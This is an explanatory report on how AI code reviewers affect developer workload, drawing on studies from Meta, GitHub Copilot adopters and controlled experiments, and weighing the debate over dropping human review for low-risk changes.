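A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a tool from the workload of the people who choose it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded 29 developers carrying out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Developers reviewed one program without help, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with an ideal review that listed every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote the ideal review themselves but told developers it came from an AI.

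Neither the ideal review nor GPT-4's review saved developers time. Even with the ideal review, which contained no false alarms, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. Reviews took more than 40 minutes on average. With GPT-4's review, developers reported more minor faults but no more serious ones, and they mostly looked at the code it had flagged. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest saving. Current models write better reviews than GPT-4 did, but the ideal review was also better than GPT-4's and did not save time.

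In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), Meta measured reviewers' time during ordinary work. The AI wrote fixes in response to human reviewers' comments but didn't criticise the code itself, and Meta randomly varied whether people saw the fixes. Reviewers who saw them spent over 5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. For someone who reviews eight hours a week, that is about 24 extra minutes.

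Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they clicked to see them. Review time no longer rose significantly, and authors applied about as many fixes as before. Reviewers had apparently been repeating a check that authors were already making, so hiding the fixes from reviewers removed work instead of shifting it to authors.

*DeputyDev* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a controlled trial with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI review tool shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the average duration of a review fell by 23% and the duration per line of code by 40%. These figures come from the tool's own developer, and "duration" may include time spent waiting for feedback, which an instant AI comment can shorten without saving the human reviewer any time.

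*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where pull requests took longer to close with AI review, even though developers resolved 73.8% of the AI's comments.

### What happens when projects adopt a tool

Over a longer period, an AI reviewer can change how much code people submit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) followed maintainers of public Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. It compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer at different times with others who hadn't adopted it.

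Xu and colleagues found that after adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, but they did not measure reviewing time. Total reviewing time would have risen unless maintainers spent at least 9% less time on each request. They may have done so, since pull requests from human accounts added about 14% fewer lines on average.

Human submissions peaked in the first month and then fell below the level among maintainers without the tool, while submissions from bot accounts kept growing. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update software libraries, and aren't AI agents.

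Human-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed were merged slightly faster than requests it didn't review, while bot-written requests that it reviewed were merged more slowly. But the comparison group included both human and bot requests, so the slower merging may have more to do with bots than with Copilot. Maintainers may also have turned Copilot on because they expected more work, in which case some of the extra reviews would have happened anyway.

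### Meta's answer to rising volume

The increase at Meta has been much larger. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that in a year the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the average change grew by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Colleagues review a smaller share of changes within 24 hours than before, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review.

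The company responded with a system called RADAR, which lets some changes through without human review. It first excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A risk model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, an AI reviewer reads the code, and automated tests run. For changes by human authors, the default setting admits only the 5% with the lowest risk scores. Some of these can go live immediately and get a human review later, while others need none. The limit can be as high as 50% for trusted automated sources.

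RADAR had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. Human reviewers would have needed about 11,000 hours to approve them at a quick two minutes each, or 55,000 hours at ten minutes each. However, many were routine changes written by another program, such as the removal of unused code, and Meta might have made fewer of them if people had to approve each one.

Changes that went through RADAR were a third as likely to be reverted as others and a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident. These figures are better evidence of which changes the system selects than of the effect of skipping review, since low-risk changes should cause fewer incidents with or without review. Experts who examined the incidents that did occur concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, which is more useful evidence about the effect of skipping review.

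The time savings are hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Median review time fell by 35%, but review time includes waiting. Meta also needs people to approve automated sources, investigate incidents and adjust the risk limits, and Adams and colleagues don't count their hours.

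### Moving the work to authors

Many reviewers would prefer code authors to do more of the checking. Of the respondents asked to choose the most helpful changes to how their teams work, 27% chose a self-review before submission and 26% chose more information about the author's intent. Some teams block changes above a certain size. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors complete rounds of AI review before a person looks at the code, which leaves authors to deal with the false alarms.

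Code authors used to do part of this work, because they had to understand code to write it by hand. Now they can ask an agent for code and submit it unread. Among respondents, 49% said that authors who couldn't explain their changes had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the missing explanations, tests and ownership that the reviewer has to make up for.

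Whether self-review reduces total effort depends on how many faults it catches. Suppose authors spend six minutes checking each of ten pull requests, an hour in total, and each fault they fix saves a reviewer 12 minutes of finding it, describing it and checking the repair. If authors find three faults, reviewers save 36 minutes but total effort rises by 24. Total effort falls only if authors find more than five faults. That threshold is lower if two people review each pull request, because both would otherwise have to deal with each fault.

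Smaller changes are easier to follow, but splitting one large change into five doesn't reduce the number of lines to read. It may add work if five reviewers each have to learn the background. Splitting may help when a large change mixes unrelated things, because a reviewer can then approve the simple parts and concentrate on the rest.

An author may need only two minutes to explain why a change is necessary, while a reviewer could spend 15 working it out from the code. But authors can now ask AI to write the explanation. Respondents said descriptions lacking context had become less common, yet they spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often than before. Interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for a change.

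Code authors could also take over some testing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 6.0 for human-written changes to 4.9 for AI-written ones. An author who runs the code and attaches the results could spare each reviewer from running it, if the reviewer trusts those results.

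The survey by Newman and colleagues can show that reviewers find these practices helpful, but not that the practices save time overall. The researchers asked what helped with the difficulties of code review and didn't measure the extra time that authors spend.

Meta has let some authors approve their own code changes. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that infers what the author wanted, compares this with what the coding agent did, and highlights the code that most needs attention. If the system finds no problems, the author confirms that the change is correct and can merge it without waiting for a colleague. Meta reverted 0.33% of these self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones, but traced no defects to the self-reviewed changes. The difference may be due to a few reverts, since only 78 authors a week were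 completing self-reviews.

The highlighting tool is a weak substitute for a human reviewer. On past changes with at least one known problem, it flagged nothing about 42% of the time, and its findings matched only about a tenth of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Meta's older AI reviewer rarely commented on security, which accounted for 2% of its comments, compared with 19% of human comments. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because the human sample included only comments that led to a change, but a programmer who relied on Meta's tool would still get little help with security.

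### The dispute over ending human review

Newman and colleagues describe two opposing views of where this should lead. One, argued by the computer scientist Martin Monperrus, is that coding agents have made human inspection obsolete. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In this view, human review is the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the full benefit of AI.

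On the other side, guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which develops a widely used operating system, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, says developers will always decide what to merge. Rahman and colleagues cite research which found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 74% required human involvement.

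Supporters of human review also value it for reasons other than finding faults. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues read pull requests mainly to keep up with what was happening in their product, and didn't want to automate that. People who stop reading code may also become worse at judging it when they need to. But these benefits are already shrinking. Reviewers learn very little from a quick approval, and 62% of respondents said reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author.

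The two sides disagree partly about how often a person catches a serious fault that tests and AI reviewers would miss. Suppose that happens in one change out of 500 and each review takes ten minutes. People then spend 83 hours reviewing for each serious fault they catch. That is worthwhile for a payment system, where a single fault could cost far more than the reviewers' wages. For changes to log messages, the rate might be one in 100,000, which would mean nearly 17,000 hours of review per fault. A company could therefore reasonably require human review for some code and drop it for the rest, as Meta does.

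Neither revert rates nor surveys measure how often human reviewers catch such faults. Meta could estimate this rate with random spot-checks of the changes that RADAR approves.
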